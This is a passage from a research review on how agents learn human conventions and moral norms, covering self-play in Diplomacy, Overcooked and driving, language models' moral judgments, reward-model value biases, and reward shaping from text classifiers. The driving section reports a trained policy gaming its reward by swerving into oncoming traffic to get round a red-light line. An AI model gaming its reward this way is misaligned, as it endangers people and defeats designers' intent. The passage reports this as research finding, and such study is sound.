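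| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score of the single copy (parity is 14.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

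DORA beat the weaker of the two older programs but scored below parity against the stronger one, so it did about average against agents trained on human games. Weak play alone doesn't explain this, because a lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored almost nothing, as did the much stronger agent whose training started from human games. Each agent did well only among agents of its own type. Two DORAs from separate training runs were also poor partners for each other, even though the runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point.

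### Why two-player games hide the problem

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent. Self-play can find this strategy without any information about people. An agent that plays it may fail to exploit a human opponent's odd habits, but those habits can't make it lose on average. This is why AlphaZero could master Go without training on human games.

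Now suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor, and each gets a point if they pass without bumping into each other.

| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps left | 1 point each | 0 points each |
| Robot keeps right | 0 points each | 1 point each |

When two agents pass each other, both keeping left and both keeping right are good equilibria. A robot that trains with copies of itself will settle on one by chance and get a perfect score. If the people in the building keep to the other side, it will bump into every one of them. The reward is correct, and more self-play won't help, because nothing in the game shows which side people use. If a task involved ten independent choices like this one, the robot would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching people on all of them. It would need only ten bits of information to get them right, but that information has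 to come from people or from somebody who knows their habits.

Diplomacy players often have to coordinate their choices. Two players who join forces against a third must agree on which unit attacks and which supports it, and the support fails unless it matches the attack exactly. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example of the general coordination problem. Agents free to invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

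The need to cooperate matters more here than the number of players. Self-play has also worked in six-player poker, where players have little reason to help each other.

### Anchoring play to human moves

The 2022 paper introduced Diplodocus, which keeps DORA's basic training loop but adds a model of human play. The researchers first trained a network to imitate moves from recorded human games. During self-play, each simulated player chooses moves by balancing its expected score against a penalty for deviating from this imitation policy, as in the anchored-policy formula of the previous section.

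The strength of the penalty, λ, varies between simulated players because real players differ in how closely they follow common practice. If two sets of orders are equally common among humans but one has an expected score five percentage points higher, the better set is only about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.0001, it is chosen almost every time. In the tournament games, Diplodocus modelled the other players using a range of λ values between these two, but chose its own moves with the lowest value after the first turn. It therefore played almost entirely for its own score. The human data mainly helped it predict the other players' moves, and did much less to restrain its own.

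Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one AI agent. The humans knew that one player was an agent but not which one. Two versions of Diplodocus, which differed in the penalties used in training, played 50 games each, as did DORA and BRBot. BRBot was trained to play as well as possible against the imitation policy.

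| Agent | Average score | Rank among the 43 participants with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest, and all three picked one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

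In the same paper, the researchers also trained an agent whose networks started from human play but which was not penalized for departing from it. During training, this agent became worse at predicting human moves, and it did far worse than Diplodocus-High against human-like opponents. Diplodocus-High improved its score while continuing to predict human moves well. The effect of the human starting point therefore faded during self-play, and the researchers had to keep the human policy in the training process to preserve it.

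All the human data in these experiments consisted of moves, with no words. Diplodocus is good evidence that human data helps an agent fit in with people, but it doesn't show that language is a better source of such data than recorded behaviour. (CICERO, a later Diplomacy program, also negotiates with people in English.)

### Pretraining on gameplay

Language models are trained in more stages than Diplodocus was, starting with broad pretraining, then examples, then ratings. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, tried the same stages on an agent that learned from gameplay instead of text. They used *Bleeding Edge*, a console game in which two teams of four fight. The agent saw only the screen pixels and chose the buttons and joystick movements.

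In pretraining, the agent learned to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play. At the start of a match, players cross a small island to one of three pads that launch them into the main area. People use all three, but the researchers then wanted the agent always to use a particular one.

The pretrained agent reached a pad 56% of the time, while random exploration never did. Further training on 300 successful human runs raised its success rate to 89%. An agent trained only on those runs failed about twice as often and seemed worse at getting back on course when it strayed.

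The researchers next trained a reward model (a network that predicts which of two attempts a person would prefer) on comparisons between the agent's attempts. When the reward model used what the agent had learned about the game, it needed about 100 comparisons to predict preferences with over 90% accuracy. It did worse with a random encoding of the screen. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make 100 comparisons in under an hour. People hope that pretraining on text will reduce the need for feedback by a similar amount.

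RL with this reward then taught the agent to use the left-hand pad consistently. The right-hand pad should have been just as easy, but the agent reached it only about 40% of the time after a day of training. Jelley and colleagues found that the earlier training on 300 runs had narrowed the agent's habits, so that it almost never went right from the starting points on the right-hand side. It therefore rarely earned the reward that would have taught it to do so. They solved this by first training the agent on the attempts the reward model scored highest. A behavioural prior can therefore slow alignment when it rarely produces the wanted behaviour.

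The experiment makes preference learning look easier than it usually is. The comparisons came from a fixed rule (the right pad beats the wrong pad, and either beats no pad) rather than from people, so they contained no mistakes or disagreements. The choice of pad also has no moral significance.

### Cooperating with people without human data

So far, human data looks close to necessary for training agents to work with people. The best evidence against this comes from *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each dish they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) had earlier reported the usual pattern in this game, with agents trained without human data doing very well with each other but drastically worse with a model of a human player.

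Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem with a method they called Fictitious Co-Play, described in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights, so that they would settle on different conventions. They saved each agent at the start, middle and end of training to get partners with different levels of skill. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all these saved partners, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

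In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with a mix of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes than teams with any other kind of agent, including one trained with an imitation of human players. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others. One participant complained that some partners got "stuck" until the human moved out of their way, while others went around. The Fictitious Co-Play agent needed unskilled partners in training. Paired with a simulated human, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per round, while a version trained only with fully trained partners averaged 4.7.

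This result shows that an agent can learn to handle human conventions without seeing them in training, if it practises with enough different ones. In the corridor, a robot trained with some partners who kept left and others who kept right would learn to watch which way the person was going. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) adds evidence for this. In its user study, an agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions scored higher than the average for people playing with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

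However, the comparison with human data was not very demanding. Strouse and colleagues used recordings of only five human games in each of five kitchens, and only half of that data to train the partner that imitated humans. They suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work better than either alone. They also warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large set of partners. Ten independent two-way choices allow 1,024 combinations, and Diplomacy has far more than ten choices. Bakhtin and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2022 and found that they had some success in simplified settings, but that none had been competitive with humans in large collaborative ones.

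A more serious limit is that Fictitious Co-Play needs a known, fixed reward. The practice partners all pursue that reward and differ only in how they do so. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows what can happen when a person wants something else. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every practice partner makes onion soup. If a human who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the trained agent spoils it. The paper proposes adding practice partners with other preferences, such as a liking for tomatoes, but then somebody has to think of the preferences people might have. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that Fictitious Co-Play does not guarantee a fit with a partner's preferences, intentions or welfare.

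### Driving learned by self-play

Driving is a harder test, since it involves many strangers and many conventions. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without any human driving data in Gigaflow, a simulator built for very large-scale self-play. The policy outperformed the previous best systems on recorded real-world scenes with human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. This result is evidence against the view that agents need human data to behave acceptably among people.

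Part of the explanation is that designers can convey many human driving conventions through the reward and the map, even though the agents train without recordings of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) counts nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists the terms used in an attempt to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. The Tartu agents earned reward for reaching waypoints, staying near the middle of the lane and pointing the right way along it. They lost reward for collisions, red lights and harsh acceleration. The map recorded which lanes a car may legally enter from each lane.

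Sisask and colleagues also show how much depends on these details. On a standard set of test routes, their two policies scored about 30 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow. The researchers examined 110 cases in which one of their policies broke the test's red-light rule. They estimate that 84% came from a difference between the training and test rules, and the other 16% from the policy gaming its reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, so the car swerved into the oncoming lane to drive round it. Gigaflow had very few red-light violations although its lights seem to have worked in much the same way, so this loophole doesn't always lead to gaming.

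However, the researchers deliberately did not reward stopping at stop signs, because their map did not distinguish them from the much more common yield signs. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to deal with. In another 24%, the car did stop for somebody, but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a danger. Self-play had taught the policy most of the practical purpose of a stop sign, which is to avoid hitting people, but not the rule that drivers should stop even at an empty junction.

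Cornelisse and colleagues replaced most of this hand-written guidance with a small amount of human driving data. The only rewards were +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. As with Diplodocus, a penalty also kept the policy close to an imitation of human behaviour. Thirty minutes of recorded driving, together with about 63 years of simulated experience, cut the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%. A system that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of recordings, had a rate of 1.6%. With only ten minutes of recordings, the total number of collisions went up. The thirty-minute version also left the road more often than pure self-play (1.4% against 0.6%), so the improvement was mostly in dealing with other traffic. The replayed drivers could not react to the agent, which makes this a limited test of coordination.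 *SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach with a much larger model of human driving, and names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

Half an hour is very little data, and it too contained no language. The small amount fits the corridor example, in which agents learn to move safely through self-play and need human data only to learn which of several workable solutions people use.

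### Conventions and moral norms

Most of what these agents did or did not learn was *convention*. A convention is one of several workable ways of doing things, and people follow it largely because others do. Everyone could drive on the other side of the road and be no worse off. A moral norm such as "don't shove old people" would still hold if everyone broke it, and it matters most when someone would gain by breaking it. Waiting one's turn at the pharmacy involves both. Whether customers stand in line or take a numbered ticket is a convention, but the idea that strong people shouldn't get served first by pushing is a moral norm.

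The games test moral norms very little. *Diplomacy* allows players to betray their allies, and a good player sometimes will. In *Overcooked*, both cooks receive the same reward, so neither can gain by harming the other. The driving agents lose reward when they crash, so they have a selfish reason to avoid hitting anybody. The example of the spoiled tomato soup comes closer to testing a moral norm, because a considerate partner would have accepted a lower score to let the other cook have what they wanted.

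Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, studied a game with more conflict. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and each tries to cross a junction first. Both start with 50 points and lose some by changing speed. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, both lose all their points, and the car's player loses another 100 and the pedestrian's player another 150. The researchers recorded 3,456 games between people and compared the successful ones with the failures. In the successful games, the outcome became predictable early, one player pressed on while the other gave way, and the player with the better position or speed usually went first.

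The researchers then trained two RL agents. One earned reward only for its own results in the game. The other's reward also included social terms, which rewarded the two players' combined welfare and penalized the agent when the outcome stayed uncertain or when both players pushed ahead or both held back. By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 15% for the task-only agent and 5% for the agent with social terms. In a tournament between ten policies, the agent with social terms had the highest individual and combined scores. A policy copied from a language model prompted with the same three principles came close behind. The task-only agent also scored fairly well for itself, but its opponents did badly. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to the example of the robot that shoves its way through a queue.

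This evidence suggests that a few hand-written terms can replace a language model in a narrow task, but the comparison has weaknesses. Both RL agents began from a network trained to imitate people, so neither learned from reward alone. The researchers also doubled the direct penalty for collision risk in the version with social terms, which could explain some of its extra safety. The tournament had no human players. Only the policies copied from the language model played against people, and in those games the one with the three principles earned a combined score 43% higher than pairs of humans did.

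The social terms also came from human data, through an analysis of thousands of human games. Training on human text was not enough to make the language models good at this task. Yang and colleagues tested five small, fast models with a prompt that described only the game and its scoring. Four of them created a higher risk of collision than human players did, and the fifth was safer only because it gave way too often. All five struck a better balance when the researchers added the three principles to the prompt.

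## What language models learn about norms from text

Three principles in a prompt could improve the language models' play in the junction game only because the models had already learned a good deal about giving way and pushing ahead. They learned some of this during pretraining, where nobody labels behavior as right or wrong.

### How predicting text teaches norms

Pretraining lowers a model's average *surprise*, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. For example, the sentence "He pushed past the old woman to reach the counter, and the whole queue thought he was very" might be followed by "rude". A model that has learned only grammar and common adjectives might give "rude" and "kind" 5% each (the percentages here are illustrative), so its surprise at "rude" would be 4.3 bits. A model that has learned how people feel about pushing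 might give "rude" 40%, which lowers the surprise to 1.3 bits. Training favours the second model whenever the next word depends on a judgement of this kind.

Word associations help a model predict moral judgments to some extent, since "pushed" often appears near complaints. But they fail if a man pushes an old woman out of the path of a falling shelf, when the word describing him is more likely to be "brave". To predict both complaints and praise well, a model has to combine the action with its circumstances. Predicting longer texts requires more inference. An advice columnist's reply depends on which of two sisters behaved worse, a story's plot may depend on a debt of gratitude that no character mentions, and a court's ruling depends on a law and on arguments about its exceptions.

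The same training also rewards a model for accurately predicting what people with bad norms would write. In a gang member's memoir, the people in the queue might have thought the man was very "tough". The model therefore learns what many kinds of people approve of, and picks up clues about who is speaking. The prediction task doesn't mark any one group's view as correct.

### The first measurements

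Jentzsch and colleagues introduced the Moral Choice Machine in 2019 as an early attempt to measure this knowledge. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) describes an extended version. It used a network that turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compared a question such as "Should I kill people?" with the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". An action's score was the question's similarity to the first answer minus its similarity to the second, averaged over ten ways of asking. "Kill time" scored above zero and "kill people" below it. The scores changed when the researchers retrained the network on books and news from different periods between 1510 and 2009, or on religious texts and constitutions.

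Several of the same researchers then examined BERT, a Google language model from 2018, in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan et al., 2021). They found a single direction in its sentence representations that roughly separated acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. An action's position along this direction correlated strongly with people's yes-or-no answers, at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 online participants. However, the researchers had picked the verbs they used to find the direction, and random verbs gave a moderate correlation at best. Some scores also differed widely from people's answers. For example, eating meat scored −0.6, the same as stealing, while the online participants put it at +0.8.

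*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much larger test called ETHICS, with over 130,000 examples. In one task, the model picks the character trait that fits a man who sees somebody running for a lift and presses the button to close the doors. In others, it judges whether an excuse is reasonable, or which of two experiences is more pleasant. The researchers left out examples on which people disagreed.

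The most useful comparison in the original results is between BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have the same basic design, though RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text. After training on the same labelled moral examples, BERT averaged 56.1% and RoBERTa 68.0%, where guessing would give 24.2%. More pretraining text thus led to better moral predictions from the same number of human labels, which is one meaning of "easier to align". But the amount of text isn't the only factor. A simple method that averaged word meanings scored only 33.5%, although it drew them from 840 billion words and word pieces, against BERT's 3 billion.

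Those models were still erratic. RoBERTa rated a half-full cup as more pleasant than a half-empty one, and the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident. Researchers later used classifiers trained on ETHICS to steer game-playing agents.

### Current models compared with people

By 2025, language models could predict everyday American norms better than nearly any individual American. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each scored 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked language models to estimate each scenario's average rating.

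GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group average by a mean of 0.68 points, and every participant's own ratings differed by more. Participants could give only whole numbers. With its estimates also rounded to whole numbers, GPT-4.5 still came closer to the group average than 99.6% of participants, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7%, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who hates singing in parks would count as inaccurate even if they knew that most people don't mind it. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings mostly reflect a shared standard, but they agree that a better test would ask people to predict the average too.

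The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All four underrated mumbling at the cinema, where it is the considerate way to talk, perhaps because the word "mumble" usually sounds bad. Three underrated reading in church, perhaps because people had hymns and prayers in mind when they rated it. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so asking a second model is a weaker check than asking a second group of people.

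Strimling and colleagues credit these results to statistical learning from text alone. But all four models had gone through post-training, so we can't tell from their answers how much came from pretraining. Studying models' internal activity helps separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven pretrained models with their post-trained versions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for each concern in a model's internal activity, they averaged the activity over scenarios about that concern and subtracted the average over other scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

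All seven pretrained models separated all five moral concerns from a baseline of breaches of convention. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so some were small. The directions representing these concerns in the models' internal activity existed before post-training, but post-training changed them. It strengthened care in one Llama model and weakened all five concerns in one Qwen model. Adding a direction to a model's internal activity also shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 cases. The models therefore use this information when they answer questions, but this doesn't show that they use it to choose actions.

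This knowledge appears early in pretraining. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examined 37 saved copies of a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, from the start of its pretraining. It reports that a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could tell "betrayed" from "greeted" by step 1,000 and could detect moral meaning that depended on several words together by about step 5,000. Accuracy levelled off near 97% on the single-word test but only about 77% on the multi-word test.

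### Sensitivity to wording

A model that has learned a norm should judge a case by its facts rather than its wording. But models often change their verdict when a case is only reworded, and often keep the same verdict when the facts change.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested the first requirement with 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers asked four models released in 2024 and 2025 who was at fault, then changed the story or how they asked.

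| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same question asked again) | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| Small irrelevant edits | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| Same events told from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No request for a verdict, only the story | 55.0% |

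Small edits to a story changed the models' answers no more than asking the same question twice did, but retelling the story in the third person or changing the order of the answer often had a larger effect. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault, but three of the four blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

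Most of the instability was in hard cases. When the story was changed, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. People may also change their verdicts on these stories, but the study had no human comparison group. Models that reason at length before answering were no steadier, with 19.4% of their verdicts changing. The result in the bottom row of the table is less certain, because another model had to sort free-form advice into verdicts. Even so, the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% when the models received only the story. It seems a model can recognise a fault when asked about it but not mention it otherwise.

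*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models can miss small changes in wording that alter the meaning of a moral scenario. The models matched human ratings on 30 scenarios that were probably close to their training text. The researchers then changed a few words so that the meaning changed. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of *rightfully* convicted prisoners than of *wrongfully* convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about the same. The paper concludes that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. That is too strong as a general rule, since the models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested mostly ignored small irrelevant edits, but the result is a good reason to distrust high scores on familiar examples.

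### Whose norms the models learn

The American results don't generalize to the rest of the world. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

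All four models underestimated how much societies differ. On average, the differences between societies in their estimates were less than half as large as those in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their average correlation with the survey on this was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect.

The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, models learn a norm well from text when people argue about it or explain it to foreigners, but badly when everyone in a society follows it without comment. Many of the norms a pharmacy robot would need are ones people follow without comment.

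The models' estimates were more accurate for more developed societies, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for other features of those societies' ratings. Prompting in the local language helped a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia could be compared directly because both had used the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the four models reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic. This failure could reflect how the researchers prompted the models as well as gaps in the models' knowledge.

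When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three of four cases, and second closest in the fourth. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, so they reflect a somewhat inaccurate picture of America.

Models also tend to exaggerate majority opinion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests based on the Moral Machine, a large online study of whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models agreed with the overall human preferences, such as saving more lives, but where people were divided, the models chose almost the same way every time. How well they matched people depended on the language of the prompt. A system that learned norms this way could correctly predict what most people think but badly underestimate how many disagree.

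People disagree less about clear wrongs, so a dataset of judgements from a few countries misses less disagreement about them. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain supplied the judgements in the ETHICS dataset, and Indian annotators agreed with 93.9% of those about everyday morality. Agreement was high partly because Hendrycks and colleagues, who built the dataset, had avoided divisive topics.

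The norms a model learns also depend on when its training text was written. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model trained only on British writing from 1800 to 1875, including parliamentary records. The model reproduces that period's prejudices about empire and gender. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie, a chatbot pretrained only on text published before 1930. They asked 240 people to predict how either Talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household.

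Participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, both before and after interacting with a model. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Talkie's verdicts were apparently worse than people had expected from the period. The two models also differ in size and style, which may explain some of the gap. Yakura and colleagues warn that a model trained on surviving texts can't establish what people in 1930 believed.

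### Reward models inherit values from pretraining

Models trained on broadly similar present-day text also differ from each other. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examined how models judge people who help others or refuse to. Newer models often judged that helping was always good and that refusing to help someone with a bad reputation was acceptable. But it found that norms changed drastically between versions of Llama, Meta's family of models, and between versions of Anthropic's Claude.

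Human feedback might remove such differences. It often works through a reward model, which developers usually make by training an existing language model further. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the starting model's values remain after this training. It covers ten leading reward models that anyone can download, six built on Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

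They ask a question with a one-word answer and have the reward model score every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without relying on a sample. Earlier work had used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both models on the same human preferences.

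To check whether this was a quirk of one question, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring everything for every version would have taken too much computing, so they scored only words from dictionaries that psychologists use. One dictionary has two scales. *Agency* covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words like "success" and "freedom", and *communion* covers relationships, with words like "family" and "love".

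For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was of medium size. In a separate search of all the tokens the two families share, even the Llama-based models' top ten contained more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33). The Gemma-based models' top ten contained five communion words and no agency words.

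The researchers found the same contrast in the language models underneath, both in post-trained versions and in versions that had only been through pretraining. They also compared the language models by rearranging the anchored-policy formula to give the reward:

r(a) = β · log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + a constant.

If Gemma is the original model π₀ and Llama is the trained model π, this is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. The ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted its logarithm by the word's average probability under the two models. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tested.

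Finally, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical settings and the same roughly 77,000 human preferences. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during about the first third of training. It then stopped narrowing, so the two reward models still ranked the words differently at the end. In runs with another dataset, largely removing the difference took about 100,000 preferences or more. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 preferences did not close its gap with Llama's.

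These runs began from post-trained models, so the evidence that the difference goes back to pretraining is that the pretrained versions show a matching pattern. The researchers did not identify which texts or design choices caused the difference. One-word answers are also very different from conduct, and valuing freedom a little more than love is hardly a moral failing. The result matters more for its implications for human feedback. The anchored-policy formula already contains the pretrained prior as π₀. If the reward r comes from a reward model built on a pretrained model, the prior also enters through r.

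Learning from text therefore gives a model a head start in identifying norms, though how much depends on the norm and the model. Nearly any current model already rates shoving an old man as wrong, so people need to supply few further judgements about that. A developer who wants to know how queues in Algiers differ from queues in Riyadh would do better to ask people in both cities than to rely on a model. When two good values compete, such as independence and closeness, the choice of starting model can affect which one gets more weight before anyone has given feedback.

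## Moral knowledge from text placed inside reward-trained agents

Since 2016, researchers have tried several ways of using moral knowledge from text to guide the choices of reward-trained agents. Most of their experiments add or remove only the moral signal and keep the agent and its task the same.

### Turning stories into rewards

Riedl and Harrison proposed in their 2016 Georgia Tech paper that an AI able to read stories could learn a culture's unstated values. They tested this in Pharmacy World, a simple grid of squares. In *Towards Learning From Stories*, they report that an agent rewarded for following a story learned to behave believably there.

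*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes a fuller system, Quixote. People write short accounts of the same event, such as a bank robbery. Quixote groups sentences with similar meanings, discards those that fit no group, and works out the orders in which the events can happen. It then matches these events to actions in a virtual bank and arranges the resulting plots as a branching tree. The agent receives a reward each time it moves forward along a branch. It must track its place in the tree, because an agent rewarded simply for entering a building might go in and out forever.

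The virtual bank has a robber named John, a teller named Sally, and the police, with 97 possible actions between them. Without stories, a reward for reaching the end of the scenario led the police to arrive at once and arrest John before he had taken anything. A reward for John leaving with the money led him to walk in, open the till himself and leave without interacting with anyone. The tree was designed to prevent sequences like these, which matched none of the stories.

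The matching step was fragile. Quixote kept 2,936 plots when it accepted loose matches between events and actions, 52 at a middle setting and only three at the strictest. The agent also learned believable rather than good behaviour from the stories, so an agent that plays John and follows them perfectly still robs the bank.

### A classifier from a comic strip

Quixote needs a new set of stories for each task. Frazier and colleagues wanted a reusable signal, so they trained classifiers to tell proper from improper behaviour in general. They took 1,387 sentences from *Goofus & Gallant* and replaced the characters' names with pronouns so that the classifiers couldn't rely on the names. They used half the sentences for training and half for testing.

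The best classifier, which started from BERT, matched the comic's labels 90.8% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the best of the older network designs. Pretraining probably explains much of this gap, although the networks also differed in design. Twenty people given the same task matched the labels 81.8% of the time, so the BERT classifier may have learned some habits of the comic's writers as well as what counts as good behavior.

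The researchers then tried the classifiers on a 1928 handbook of story plots and on summaries of science-fiction shows and films. Without further training, the best accuracy was 74% on the plots and 73% on the summaries. It rose to 84% and 87% after training on labelled examples from each collection. Al Nahian and colleagues later cited 83% and 85% as the results without further training, but Frazier and colleagues' tables show accuracy that high only after training on the labelled examples. The difference matters because the agents in the next experiment used the classifier in unfamiliar settings without further training.

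### Three small worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues built three text worlds, each with a different conflict between the task and good behaviour. In Playground World, the agent collects its sports gear, joins a team meeting and goes out to play. It can also help or interrupt its teammates, though the task requires neither. In Superhero World, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. It can beat up an informant and shoot the robber, or do the informant a favour and talk the robber into surrendering, which takes longer. Clerk World is their post-office example, except that the agent also loses the reward for one form each time it stops to help somebody.

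The researchers compared an agent trained only on the task reward with agents that also used the classifier. Two versions multiplied the task reward by a score from the classifier. A third used *policy shaping*, which leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts the agent's preferences among actions just before it chooses one.

| World | Task reward only | Reward multiplied by moral score | Policy shaping |
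|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Skipped the optional social actions | About 40% "normative" actions in one version | About 40% "normative" actions |
| Superhero | Mostly took the violent route | Almost always took the peaceful route | Took the peaceful route more often than not |
| Clerk | Didn't help | Hardly ever helped | Helped much more, but earned only about 40% of the best task score |

Policy shaping therefore clearly won only in Clerk World, and it lost in Superhero World. It won in Clerk World partly because helping a customer earns no task reward there. The first two versions multiply that reward by a moral score, which still gives zero, so nothing offset the lost form. Policy shaping can make helping more likely even when it earns no reward.

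The researchers warn about *adding* a moral reward to the task reward. Their main experiments don't test this warning, but a simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose stamping a form earns 1 point, and helping someone means stamping one fewer form but earns a moral bonus. With a bonus of 0.9 the best policy never helps, and with a bonus of 1.1 it helps at every opportunity and neglects the forms. A designer who wants something in between has to combine the two rewards another way.

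The classifier's scores cast doubt on how much moral knowledge the agents were using. The researchers collected three one-sentence descriptions of each action from people, and the classifier scored them. Average scores for some actions are below.

| Action | Score for "proper" | Score for "improper" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help someone (Clerk World) | 0.360 | 0.250 | +0.110 |
| Stamp a form | 0.361 | 0.271 | +0.090 |
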